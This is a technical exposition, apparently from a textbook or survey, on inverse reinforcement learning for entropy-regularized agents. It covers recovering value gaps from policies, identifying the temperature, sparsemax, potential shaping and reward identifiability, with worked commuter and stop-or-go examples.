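| Sparsemax, τ = 1 | 60%, 40%, 0 | 60%, 40%, 0 | The gap between the first two exactly, and a minimum for the third |

If an agent following a sparsemax policy never takes an action, that action is worse than the best one by at least τ times the best action's probability. An observer who knows only that the agent loses little can't infer anything about the value of an action it never takes.

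Martins and Astudillo show that with two actions, sparsemax chooses the better one with probability (1 + g)/2 for a gap g between 0 and 1, and with probability 1 for any larger gap. At τ = 1, a commuter with a Tsallis bonus would therefore always take Elm Street, which is a minute faster than Oak Street, and would do the same if Oak Street took an hour. Unlike a softmax policy, this policy is greedy at any temperature up to the size of the gap.

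### The general condition

Geist and colleagues treat all such bonuses together. In each state the agent maximizes Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − Ω(π), where the regularizer Ω is a penalty on the policy, such as τ times the negative entropy. They require Ω to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as much as some parabola, so each set of Q-values has exactly one best policy. The maximum of the objective, as a function of the Q-values, generalizes the log-sum-exp, and its gradient generalizes the softmax.

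Uniqueness guarantees that the Q-values determine the probabilities, but the observer needs the reverse. At the optimum the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action it uses to another, so for any two actions with positive probability

Q(a) − Q(b) = ∂Ω/∂π(a) − ∂Ω/∂π(b)

For negative Shannon entropy, the derivative is τ(log π(a) + 1), and the equation becomes τ log[π(a)/π(b)]. For the Tsallis version, the derivative is τπ(a), which gives the subtraction rule. Calculating value gaps from the policy can be easier than calculating the policy, which depends on a threshold that has to be solved for. Because of this threshold, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, knew of explicit formulas for the optimal policy only under Shannon entropy and a few members of the Tsallis family. The threshold cancels from the difference between two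 actions.

If the agent never uses action b, the equation becomes an inequality, and the left side may be larger than the right. Whether this can happen depends on how Ω behaves near zero probability. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) calls a regularizer steep if its gradient grows without limit as the policy approaches a point where some action has no probability. Shannon entropy is steep. Moving a tiny probability onto an unused action adds so much bonus per unit of probability that it increases the agent's objective however bad the action is. The Tsallis bonus rises at only a finite rate there, so a large enough gap outweighs it and the action stays unused. With a known steep regularizer, every action has positive probability and the policy determines every gap.

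*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states the inversion more broadly, for any strongly convex and differentiable regularizer, but the sparsemax example shows that this needs a qualification. Jeon and colleagues give a formula that turns an observed policy into a reward under which that policy is optimal. For Shannon entropy with τ = 1, this reward is log π. For the sparsemax probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the formula gives rewards of −0.16, −0.36 and −0.76. These rewards would produce the same probabilities, and the gap of 0.2 between the first two actions is correct. But the formula puts the third action 0.6 below the first, which is the smallest gap consistent with the behaviour, and the true gap is five times as large.

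Assuming the wrong regularizer also distorts the gaps between actions the agent does use. An observer who mistook the sparsemax policy for a softmax would calculate a gap of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 between the first two actions, about twice the true gap, and an infinite gap for the third.

The assumed rule also determines what kind of value the gaps describe. If the commuter is soft-optimal, her gap of 1.31 minutes at the first junction is a difference in soft value. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the same choices mean that the highway actually takes 1.31 minutes longer.

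### How much more an observer can learn

A rule that depends on value gaps can make imperfect behaviour more informative than perfect behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the difference with simulated people, whose true rewards the researchers knew. In these comparisons they gave the observer the correct behaviour model, including the type of irrationality and usually its exact strength. (With a wrong model, the observer sometimes did worse than by ignoring the behaviour altogether.)

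The simplest case has one state and two actions. The first action's reward is a whole number from 1 to some maximum, and the second action's reward is zero. A rational agent always takes the first action, so its policy doesn't reveal the size of the reward. A softmax agent takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−r/τ)), where r is the first action's reward and τ is the temperature. This probability is different for every r, so an observer who knows it and τ can identify r exactly, however many possible rewards there are.

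The result concerns exact probabilities. At τ = 1, the agent would pass over a reward of 10 about 45 times in a million choices and a reward of 11 about 17 times, so telling the two rewards apart would require a very long record of its choices.

Behaviour can be informative without being random. Chan and colleagues also describe an artificial agent that encodes each possible reward as a different deterministic policy. But the number of deterministic policies is finite (1,024 with ten states and two actions), which limits how much information this code can convey. A random policy has no such limit because its action probabilities are continuous.

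To see what happens with limited data, Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision processes with ten states and two actions each. Three of the states gave rewards, each with four possible values, making 64 possible reward settings. The observer watched for 3, 15 or 30 steps and calculated the exact probability of each setting. They scored the observer by its log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true setting. Certainty in the right answer scores zero, and an even spread over all 64 settings scores log 64, or about 4.16.

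They compared a rational agent with eight kinds of irrational agent, each at many strengths. Given enough data, seven of the eight were more informative than the rational agent at some strength. The exception was an agent that responds less than proportionally to large rewards and weights losses differently from gains. With 30 steps, an agent that overestimates the chance of good outcomes was the most informative. An agent that treats possible outcomes as almost equally likely was second, and one that chooses by a softmax with τ = 0.1 was third.

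The statistical test used each kind of irrationality at its best strength, so it shows only that some amount of irrationality can help. Many strengths made the observer's task harder, especially at the extremes, where a softmax agent is nearly greedy or nearly uniform.

A second experiment placed the agent on a small grid with icy squares, holes and two goals. In one example, the rational agent behaves the same way whether each goal is worth 1 point or 4. A softmax agent makes fewer mistakes when each goal is worth 4, because every gap in value between its actions is larger. An observer who knows the temperature can therefore learn the size of the rewards as well as their ratio.

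The largest experiment simulated a driver trying to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed. The four possible rewards differed only in the weight on speed. An observer who gave each reward equal probability would have a log loss of log 4, or 1.386. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged similarly under all four rewards, and the observer's log loss was 1.383. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, a strong enough preference for speed led it to leave the road to overtake the front car, and the observer's log loss fell to 0.690.

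The improvement of 0.696 is almost exactly log 2, the amount the observer would gain from seeing which of two manoeuvres the driver chose if two of the four weights led to each. At a horizon of five steps the improvement was 0.562, which matches a split of three weights to one. The observer apparently learned little about the weight beyond what the choice of manoeuvre revealed.

A second inference method, which searches for the single best-fitting set of weights, showed the same pattern. The cosine similarity between its estimate and the true weights (1 means they are proportional) fell from 0.999 at three steps to 0.350 at seven, even though the researchers started the search from the true weights.

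These drivers optimized their steering and acceleration at every step instead of randomizing like the softmax agents, so the researchers had to add an artificial noise model to calculate probabilities for the observer. Short-sightedness made the drivers' choices depend on how much they valued speed, so the driving task supports the broader claim that informative behaviour varies with the reward. The evidence that noise itself can help comes from the two-action proof and the small simulated environments.

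## Setting the temperature

An observer who doesn't know τ can calculate value gaps only as multiples of τ. Observing the agent for longer or in more states doesn't reveal τ, so it has to come from a source other than the agent's behaviour.

### Why behaviour leaves the scale open

Suppose one agent has reward r and temperature τ, and another has reward cr and temperature cτ, for some positive number c. At every step the second agent collects

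cr(s, a) + cτ H(π(·|s)) = c [r(s, a) + τ H(π(·|s))]

which is c times what the first collects. Multiplying an objective by a positive number does not change which policy maximizes it, so both agents follow the same policy. Their soft Q-values differ by the factor c, which cancels in Q_soft/τ. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, meet the same problem in two-player games where each player responds to the other by a softmax. An observer there cannot tell a highly rational player with little at stake from an erratic player with a lot at stake.

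The argument holds for any transition probabilities and any discount factor, so the two agents would still behave identically if they moved to a new city. Records from several environments can help determine other properties of the reward, but not its scale, as long as the agent keeps the same reward and temperature throughout.

### Information that fixes the scale

For an artificial agent, the observer may be able to read τ from the training code. Cao and colleagues and Belomestny and colleagues both treat τ as known. With τ known, the observer can recover gaps in the units of the training reward, provided that training came close to the optimum for that τ.

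Many algorithms change τ during training. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how soft actor-critic does this. The designer chooses a target entropy, and the algorithm raises τ when the policy is less random than the target and lowers it when the policy is more random. The observer then needs the final value of τ, but even that may not match the policy exactly, because each change in τ also changes the Q-values that the algorithm is trying to learn. The observer can't use the target entropy in place of τ, because if the designer doubled every reward and kept the same target, the algorithm would settle on the same policy at twice the temperature.

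A known value difference also works. If the observer knows the gap between actions a and b in one state, then

τ = gap / log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)]

At the second junction, the commuter takes Elm Street 73% of the time, so her log-odds of taking it are 1. An observer who times both streets and finds Elm one minute faster can conclude that τ is one minute, and that the gap of 1.31τ at the first junction is 1.31 minutes. This assumes that she cares only about time when she chooses between the streets. The observer also needs to know a difference in soft Q-value. A difference in immediate reward is enough here only because both streets lead straight home.

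Knowing the reward of one action in each state does not determine τ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses such known rewards, for example zero for doing nothing, to select one reward function from the many that fit a policy. But it sets τ = 1 beforehand, and any other τ would also give exactly one reward function that fits both the policy and the known rewards.

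Economists often use prices to set the temperature. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) explains that fixing the coefficient on cost at −1 in a softmax model of choice turns the other coefficients into valuations in money. Suppose a new 50-cent toll on the highway raises the commuter's use of the local road from 79% to 91%. The logarithm of her odds of taking the local road has risen by 1, so τ is 50 cents, and the local road was originally worth about 66 cents more to her than the highway. The calculation fails if something else changed with the toll, such as the amount of traffic. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, therefore makes exogenous costs, meaning costs unrelated to influences the observer can't see, a condition for valuing travel time.

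### What a convention loses

Without such information, researchers choose a convention. They may set τ = 1, which expresses every gap as a multiple of the true temperature, or fix the overall size of the reward. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) lists both kinds of normalization as remedies, along with money units and outside information.

Setting the temperature by convention preserves the ranking of actions and the ratios between gaps. It also doesn't affect predictions of how the same agent would act in a new environment, since all the scaled pairs of reward and temperature predict the same behaviour. But it loses the gaps' absolute sizes, so the observer can't tell whether the agent would give up its preferred action for a dollar. The observer also can't compare the strength of different agents' preferences. If one agent's log-odds between two actions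 are 2 and another's are 1, the first may care twice as much about the difference or may have half the temperature.

Virk and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong length for the vector of reward weights, using simulated games with 20 actions per player. Their method estimates the weights divided by the temperature τ, then uses the assumed length to separate the two. The true length was 5 and the true temperature was 2, so an observer who assumed a length of 1 would estimate a temperature of 0.4 and make every weight a fifth of its true size. The error in the relative weights stayed low as the researchers varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true length to ten times the true length.

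A convention can also affect what a study appears to discover. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) analysed 140 yearly migration tracks from 79 white storks. It gave every reward the same overall size and let birds with the same reward have different temperatures. A model with four rewards and three temperatures scored better on a standard model-selection criterion than the alternatives with one shared temperature. The paper also proves that, for long enough tracks, a model with a single temperature cannot reproduce a model with several temperatures and the same number of groups.

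That proof depends on the fixed size of the rewards. If the size could vary, we could divide each reward by its temperature, set every temperature to 1, and describe the same storks with twelve rewards. The version with shared rewards is simpler, which is a reason to prefer it. But we cannot tell from the tracks alone that two birds want the same thing equally strongly and differ only in how randomly they act.

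### Temperatures that vary by state

So far the temperature has been the same in every state, but a driver might choose more erratically in heavy traffic than on an empty road. The recovery formula still holds in each state if the observer uses that state's temperature, but using a single τ for all states makes comparisons between them unreliable. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in each of two states, and neither choice affects what happens later.

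| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 1 | 3 |
| True temperature | 0.5 | 3 |
| Probability of the better action | 88% | 73% |
| Gap inferred with τ = 1 in both states | 2 | 1 |

The observer concludes that the choice in state A matters twice as much as the one in state B, when it matters a third as much. The observer could not detect the mistake from behaviour, because an agent with gaps of 2 and 1 and a constant temperature of 1 has the same policy. Within each state, the ranking of the actions and the ratios between gaps are still correct. To compare the states, the observer would need a known value difference in each.

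If an agent adjusted its temperature to keep its entropy the same in every state, the better of two actions would have the same probability everywhere, whatever the gap between them. Zhan and colleagues criticize soft actor-critic for imposing one entropy target on all states, but the algorithm uses a single temperature at any given time and meets the target only on average. A fully trained policy is therefore still more random where the gaps are small.

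### The sampling temperature of a deployed model

Language models have a second temperature, which has nothing to do with training. When a deployed model generates text, the software divides the logits by a number T before applying the softmax. This raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

π_T(a|s) ∝ π(a|s)^(1/T) ∝ exp(Q_soft(s, a)/(τT))

The second step assumes a policy trained with an entropy bonus. At T = 1 the model samples from its trained policy, and at lower temperatures it favours the most likely tokens more strongly. An observer who knows τ but not T will miscalculate every gap by a factor of 1/T. In the earlier example with Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0 and τ = 0.5, sampling at T = 0.5 changes the probabilities to 59%, 40% and 1%. The formula then gives gaps of 0.2 and 2.0, twice the true ones.

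With a KL penalty, the error is a single factor only if the reference policy is uniform, because the exponent 1/T also acts on the reference probabilities. The corrected formula is

τ[T log π_T(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s)] = Q_soft(s, a) + a constant for the state

In the example, suppose the reference probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. An observer who overlooks the temperature T = 0.5 would estimate the first action's advantage as 0.15 lower than the second's, when it is actually 0.1 higher. If both models were sampled at the same T, the estimated differences between advantages would again be off only by a single common factor.

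A policy sampled at T is also generally not the soft-optimal policy for temperature τT, because its Q-values still come from training at τ. A commuter trained at τ = 1 and sampled at T = 0.5 takes the local road 93% of the time, while one trained at τ = 0.5 takes it 89% of the time because she values the later choice of streets less.

### Very low temperatures and tied actions

As τ approaches zero, the odds of an inferior action against the best one fall as exp(−gap/τ). At τ = 0.05, an action with a gap of 0.1 still appears about once for every seven times the agent takes the best action, but one with a gap of 1 appears about once in 485 million choices. Even in a million choices, an observer who only counts them is unlikely to see an action more than about 14τ below the best, a gap of 0.7 here.

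Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that soft Q-values converge to ordinary ones as the temperature falls, so a low temperature has the benefit of bringing the recovered gaps closer to differences in reward alone. At the first junction, the commuter's soft and ordinary gaps differ by 0.31 minutes at τ = 1, but by less than 0.00001 minutes at τ = 0.1.

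Tied actions behave differently, because the temperature cancels. The driver with two equally fast routes home prefers the one with a later choice of streets by 2:1, however low the temperature is. The value gap between the routes, τ log 2, goes to zero with the temperature, but the policy depends on the gap divided by τ, which is always log 2.

In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) prove that in a finite problem the optimal entropy-regularized policy converges as τ approaches zero. Among all policies with the highest expected return, the limit is the one that stays closest to the reference policy over the whole future. With a uniform reference, it may therefore strongly favour one of two tied actions because that action leads to states where it can randomize more.

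They also propose temperature decoupling, a way to treat tied actions alike. The agent calculates its soft Q-values at one temperature, σ, and chooses its actions at a higher one, τ, with σ shrinking faster than τ. This amounts to sampling at T = τ/σ. The driver's odds become 2^(σ/τ) to 1. With σ = τ² and τ = 0.1, they are 1.07 to 1, and they approach an even split as τ shrinks. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent ends up choosing among the optimal actions in proportion to their reference probabilities.

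They demonstrated the difference in a simulated problem with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9. In one state, both actions were optimal. The ordinary method put almost all the probability on one of them, while the decoupled method approached an even split. The ordinary method can favor one of two tied actions this heavily because later bonuses accumulate, and with these settings the odds can reach 2⁹, or 512 to 1. For a decoupled agent, the correct temperature in the recovery formula is τ, the one at which the agent acts, and the formula then gives the gaps between the soft Q-values for σ.

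### What survives a wrong temperature

An observer who assumes the wrong constant temperature can still rank policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents, assuming the observer has unlimited data and knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. If the observer gets only τ wrong, the inferred reward orders all policies by expected return exactly as the true reward does. For both kinds of agent, any other error about how the agent chooses actions can change this order.

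Assuming 2τ instead of τ doubles the inferred reward, which doesn't change how it ranks policies. By the scaling argument at the start of this section, two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from changes that shift every policy's return by the same amount.

The guarantee does not extend to temperatures that vary by state. Suppose the agent in the table visits both states equally often. A policy that errs only in state A has a true loss of 1 per visit to that state, and a policy that errs only in state B has a true loss of 3, so the first policy is better. But the inferred gaps are 2 in state A and 1 in state B, which makes the second policy look better.

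Even with a constant temperature, some uses of the reward require more than a correct ordering. If a developer trains a new agent on a reward inferred at 2τ but sets its entropy bonus at τ, the new agent will act less randomly than the original. If the developer adds a separate penalty, such as one for tolls, it will have half its intended weight relative to the doubled reward, and the best policy for the combined reward may change.

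## What one policy fixes about rewards, state values and ordinary advantages

The soft advantages an observer reads from a policy combine the reward for an action with everything that follows it, including later entropy bonuses. To separate these parts, the observer also needs the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The observer can then calculate the ordinary advantages exactly, but the rewards still depend on one unknown number per state.

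### One reward for each choice of state values

An action's soft advantage equals its reward, plus the discounted soft value of the next state, minus the soft value of the current one. The recovery formula sets this equal to τ log π(a|s), so

r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + V_soft(s) − γ E[V_soft(s′)]

The observer knows the first term on the right but not the soft values. Cao and colleagues prove that the policy puts no restriction on them. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, any discount factor below 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then there is exactly one reward function that makes the policy soft-optimal and makes v its soft value:

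r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Only one such reward is possible, because the first equation determines it from the policy and the soft values. If v gives the values of the next states, the soft Q-value of an action is r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)], which simplifies to τ log π(a|s) + v(s). The log-sum-exp of these Q-values is v(s), because the probabilities add up to 1, and their softmax is π. So v solves the soft Bellman equations for this reward, and π is the matching policy.

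The last step is to rule out any other solution. Cao and colleagues subtract v from the true soft value in each state. The average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the smallest difference is at least γ times an average of the differences in the next states, and therefore at least γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the smallest difference cannot be negative. A similar argument shows that the largest cannot be positive, so the true soft value equals v everywhere.

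Cao and colleagues also give a version for problems with a fixed number of steps, in which γ can equal 1 and the value at the end is known. It applies to the commuter, whose trip ends at home with a value of zero. The observer can choose any values for the two junctions. If the observer chooses the true soft values, −10.45 and −4.69, the formula returns the true rewards. The local road's reward, for example, is −0.24 − 10.45 + 4.69 = −6.

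Suppose the observer instead gives the second junction a value of −8.69. The reward for the local road becomes −2, and the rewards for Elm Street and Oak Street become −9 and −10. Under these rewards the local road takes four minutes less and each street takes four minutes more, so every route home takes as long as before. The commuter would make the same choices, so the observer cannot tell from them how the driving time is split between the two parts of the trip.

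The count of unknowns is the same as for soft Q-values: the policy leaves one number open in each state, here the state value.

Economists knew of this limit earlier. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar, who showed in 2002 that two reward functions in a dynamic discrete choice model differ only by such a function of the state if they produce the same choice probabilities. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding result for agents with an entropy bonus.

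### A reward for every policy

The simplest choice is to set every state value to zero, which leaves r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls this the myopic reward. The expected reward in each state exactly cancels the entropy bonus, so every soft value is zero. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one next state to another and chooses by immediate reward alone.

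Every policy with positive probabilities is therefore soft-optimal for at least one reward, so a perfect fit is no evidence that an agent optimizes anything. The diner who rolls a die, for example, can be fitted perfectly without optimizing anything. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the reward inferred from such an agent is still mathematically well defined, but it need not be the agent's actual reward.

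The same limit applies to more complicated algorithms. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Kang analyses, trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from an imitating agent's. The classifier scores each step by a reward g(s) plus the change in a state value, γh(s′) − h(s), and its designers hoped training would separate the two parts.

If training succeeds completely, the classifier can no longer distinguish the expert from the imitator. Kang shows that, with τ = 1 and deterministic transitions, its score then equals log π(a|s), the soft advantage, which the observer could have calculated directly from the expert's policy. Extracting a reward from this score also requires assuming that the reward depends only on the state and that the states are suitably connected. If the reward can depend on the action, the state values are as arbitrary as before.

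### Potential shaping

The changes that leave a soft-optimal policy alone have a longer history in reinforcement learning. Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent, for instance for moving closer to a goal. A careless bonus can change the best behaviour. If a robot earns a point for each step towards its goal and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect points forever by moving back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid such errors. The engineer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each state and changes the reward to

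r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. The robot now gains when it moves to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back.

Over a whole trajectory, the extra rewards nearly all cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the discounted return, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot influence it because it depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers a state's value and the Q-values of all its actions by Φ(s) under every policy. The advantages stay the same because they are the Q-values minus the state's value.

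Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping lowers the soft Q-values by Φ(s) too. The soft state values fall by the same amount, so shaping also preserves the soft advantages and the soft-optimal policy. The theorem of Cao and colleagues implies that if two rewards come from the same policy with state values v₁ and v₂, the second reward is the first shaped by the potential v₁ − v₂. The four minutes that moved from the local road to the two streets correspond to a potential of 4 at the second junction and zero elsewhere.

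*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change certain to preserve the optimal policy when nothing is known about the environment. In a known environment, many other changes may leave a greedy policy optimal. But any change in a soft-optimal policy's advantages alters some action probability, so at a known temperature, the rewards that fit the policy differ only by potential shaping, even in a single environment.

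Shaping leaves some reward comparisons unchanged. If two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, their state-value terms are equal, and the soft gap between them is their difference in reward. Elm Street and Oak Street are an example, since both lead home. Skalse and colleagues calculate that shaping changes the discounted reward along a path of n steps by γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). This change is the same for any two paths with the same length and endpoints, so the policy also determines the difference between their discounted rewards.

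### Recovering ordinary advantages

Because shaping leaves ordinary advantages unchanged, every reward that fits the policy gives the same ones. The observer can therefore use whichever reward is most convenient, and the myopic reward requires no knowledge of the state values. The method is to treat τ log π as the reward and solve the problem without an entropy bonus:

Q₀(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + γ E[max_b Q₀(s′, b)]

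The ordinary advantage of an action is Q₀(s, a) minus the largest Q₀ in the same state. Q₀ is lower than the agent's ordinary Q-value by V_soft(s), because τ log π is the true reward shaped with the soft value as the potential. This shift is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels in the subtraction.

For the commuter, the myopic rewards are −0.24 for the local road, −1.55 for the highway, −0.31 for Elm Street and −1.31 for Oak Street. The best continuation after the local road is Elm Street, which gives a total of −0.55, compared with −1.55 for the highway. The difference is one minute, which is the true ordinary gap, while the soft gap is 1.31.

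*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves more generally that, in a given environment, the myopic reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies that start from the same state. An observer who doesn't know the true reward can therefore calculate how much reward the agent gives up by randomizing, or how much better or worse another policy would do.

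Cao and colleagues point out that an observer can estimate the transition probabilities from a long record of the agent's behaviour by counting which states follow each action. The discount factor is harder to obtain. Their theorem holds for any discount factor, so whatever value the observer assumes, some reward will explain the policy.

An unknown temperature is a smaller problem because it only rescales the myopic rewards. The observer can still find which action has the higher ordinary value and the ratios between the ordinary gaps.

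### When the agent prefers the action with less reward

Soft and ordinary gaps can rank two actions in opposite orders. Suppose an agent with τ = 0.5 and no discounting must choose between "stop" and "go". Stopping gives a reward of 1 and ends the problem. Going gives 0 and leads to a second state with two actions, each of which gives 0.8 and ends the problem. Stopping therefore gives 0.2 more total reward.

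In the second state the agent chooses evenly and receives an entropy bonus of 0.5 × log 2 = 0.347. The soft value of that state is 1.147, which is also the soft Q-value of going. The soft gap is 0.147 in favour of going, so the agent goes 57.3% of the time.

| | Stop | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-value | 1 | 0.8 |
| Soft Q-value | 1 | 1.147 |
| Probability | 42.7% | 57.3% |
| Myopic reward, τ log π | −0.425 | −0.279 |
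| Myopic reward for the later choice | none | −0.347 |
| Total myopic reward | −0.425 | −0.625 |

The last row gives the correct ordinary gap of −0.2 for going, even though the observer never saw a reward. Each later action subtracts 0.347 in myopic reward, which cancels the bonus that made going attractive. By randomizing, the agent averages a total of −0.540, about 0.115 less reward per attempt than the −0.425 it would get by always stopping.

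Assuming the wrong discount factor would change the answer. An observer who assumed γ = 0.5 would count only half of the later −0.347 and calculate a gap of −0.027. At any assumed discount factor below about 0.42, going would appear to earn more reward than stopping.

Suppose the observer believes the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it applies a softmax to ordinary Q-values. The observer would then interpret the log-odds as the ordinary gap and conclude that going earns 0.147 more reward. Going actually earns less, and a Boltzmann-rational agent with the true rewards would go only 40% of the time.

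The observer cannot detect the mistake from the behaviour. If each later action had a reward of 1.147 instead of 0.8, a Boltzmann-rational agent would go 57.3% of the time and then choose evenly between the later actions, exactly as the soft-optimal agent does with the true rewards. The two explanations differ on which first action leads to more reward, so the observer has to choose between them on other grounds.

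The agent prefers going only if τ log 2 exceeds the 0.2 of reward it gives up by going, so the reversal requires a temperature above about 0.29. At τ = 0.05, the agent goes only 3.5% of the time.

### How far the soft and ordinary gaps can differ

If the observer doesn't know the transition probabilities, it is still possible to limit the error from treating a soft gap as an ordinary one. Let n be the number of actions in each state. A soft-optimal agent could always follow the best ordinary policy, so its soft value is at least V*(s). It also cannot earn more than V*(s) in reward or more than τ log n in bonus at each step. Adding up the discounted bonuses gives

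V*(s) ≤ V_soft(s) ≤ V*(s) + τ log n/(1 − γ)

A soft Q-value contains only the bonuses that come after the current action. It exceeds the ordinary Q-value by γ times the average excess in the next state, an amount between zero and γτ log n/(1 − γ). The soft gap and the ordinary gap between two actions therefore differ by at most

γτ log n/(1 − γ)

The stop-or-go problem has no discounting, but the agent makes at most one later choice, so the corresponding limit is τ log 2, or 0.347. The actual difference is 0.147 − (−0.2) = 0.347, which equals the limit.

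When the soft gap is larger than the limit, its sign must be right. The temperature cancels from this condition, which becomes a requirement on the ratio of the two probabilities:

π(a|s)/π(b|s) > n^(γ/(1 − γ))

With two actions and γ = 0.5, an action that is more than twice as likely as the other must have the higher ordinary value. To guarantee this, the ratio must exceed 512 when γ = 0.9 and about 6 × 10²⁹ when γ = 0.99. The general limit is therefore too weak to be useful for agents that plan far ahead, and the observer needs to know which states the actions lead to.

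The actual error is often much smaller than the limit, because only the difference between the two actions' later bonuses matters. If both actions lead to states where the agent will collect the same total bonus, the soft gap equals the ordinary gap at any temperature.

### What different kinds of policy leave open

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward leave the behavior of several kinds of agent unchanged. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action, which allows a second kind of change that doesn't affect behavior. Suppose the highway takes 10 minutes in light traffic and 20 in heavy traffic, and traffic is heavy on a fifth of days, so the average is 12 minutes. A commuter who chooses her road before she knows the traffic would behave the same way if the highway took 12 minutes every day.

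They call this kind of change S′-redistribution. It moves reward between possible next states without changing the average reward for any action. With the temperature, transition probabilities and discount factor known, their main results for policies are as follows.

| What the observer knows | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary or soft Q-values | Redistribution over next states |
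| Ordinary advantages | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Soft-optimal policy | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Boltzmann-rational policy | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| Greedy policy that uses all the best actions | Any change that keeps the same best actions |

Ordinary advantages and a soft-optimal policy have the same entry because each determines the other in a known environment. Q-values are more informative because they also contain the state values. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution is no longer possible, and the quantities in the second, third and fourth rows determine the reward up to shaping.

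The proof for a Boltzmann-rational agent is simpler than for a soft-optimal one. Its most likely action has an ordinary advantage of zero, so the ordinary advantage of any action is

τ log[π(a|s)/max_b π(b|s)]

The observer can do this step without knowing the transition probabilities. The observer needs them only to turn the advantages into rewards, and the state values can again be chosen freely there.

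The entries for soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents match, and two rewards that produce the same policy in one kind of agent also produce the same policy in the other. But a given policy fits a different set of rewards under each assumption, so an observer who assumes the wrong kind of agent can infer the wrong rewards. In the stop-or-go problem, going has an ordinary gap of −0.2 under every reward that fits a soft-optimal agent and +0.147 under every reward that fits a Boltzmann-rational agent. Potential shaping cannot turn one set of rewards into the other.

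For a greedy policy, Skalse and colleagues define the remaining freedom with a function Ψ that serves as the new state value. A new reward R₂ is acceptable if

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the best actions and only for them. The inequality lets an inferior action be worse by any amount. In the stop-or-go problem, the greedy policy stops, and in the second state it may use either of the equal actions. Rewards of 0.99 for both later actions would fit this policy, and so would rewards of −50. The restriction to a policy that uses all the best actions matters, because otherwise an unused action might tie with the chosen one.

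The results concern complete policies, including the agent's choices in states it rarely or never reaches. An observer who has only records of behaviour learns nothing about rewards in states the agent never reaches. A soft-optimal agent takes every action with positive probability, so the only states it can never reach are those that no sequence of actions leads to. A greedy agent may also miss states it could have reached. For example, one that always stops never visits the second state, so its trajectories do not show that the two actions there are equally good.

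Redistribution matters when the environment changes. If traffic becomes heavy on half of all days, the highway's average time rises to 15 minutes under the first set of rewards but stays at 12 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever an action's transition probabilities change, redistribution can give that action any expected reward in the new environment. This result requires a reward that can vary with the next state. Even without that, the freedom to shape the reward can make predictions for a new environment wrong.

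### Continuous states and actions

Cao et al. and Skalse et al. prove their theorems for finite sets of states and actions, although Cao et al. expected most of their results to carry over to continuous problems. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour provide such an extension for problems with a fixed number of steps. It covers very general state and action spaces, including continuous positions and steering angles, and allows the reward and transition probabilities to change from step to step.

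Two bounded rewards produce the same soft-optimal action densities exactly when they differ by potential shaping. The potential may vary with time, and it must be zero after the last step. An observer who sees only trajectories also cannot determine the reward on any set of states and actions that soft-optimal behaviour reaches with probability zero. For example, the probability that a driver steers at exactly 3 degrees is zero, so the reward for that single angle could change without affecting the distribution of trajectories. These sets are the same for every bounded reward, because a soft-optimal policy gives positive density to all actions.

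Their proof includes another test for an invisible change, which treats the amount added to the reward as a reward in its own right, without an entropy bonus. The change is invisible exactly when all advantages computed from this added reward under the agent's policy are zero, apart from events of probability zero. In other words, the added reward gives the agent no reason to prefer any action to another.

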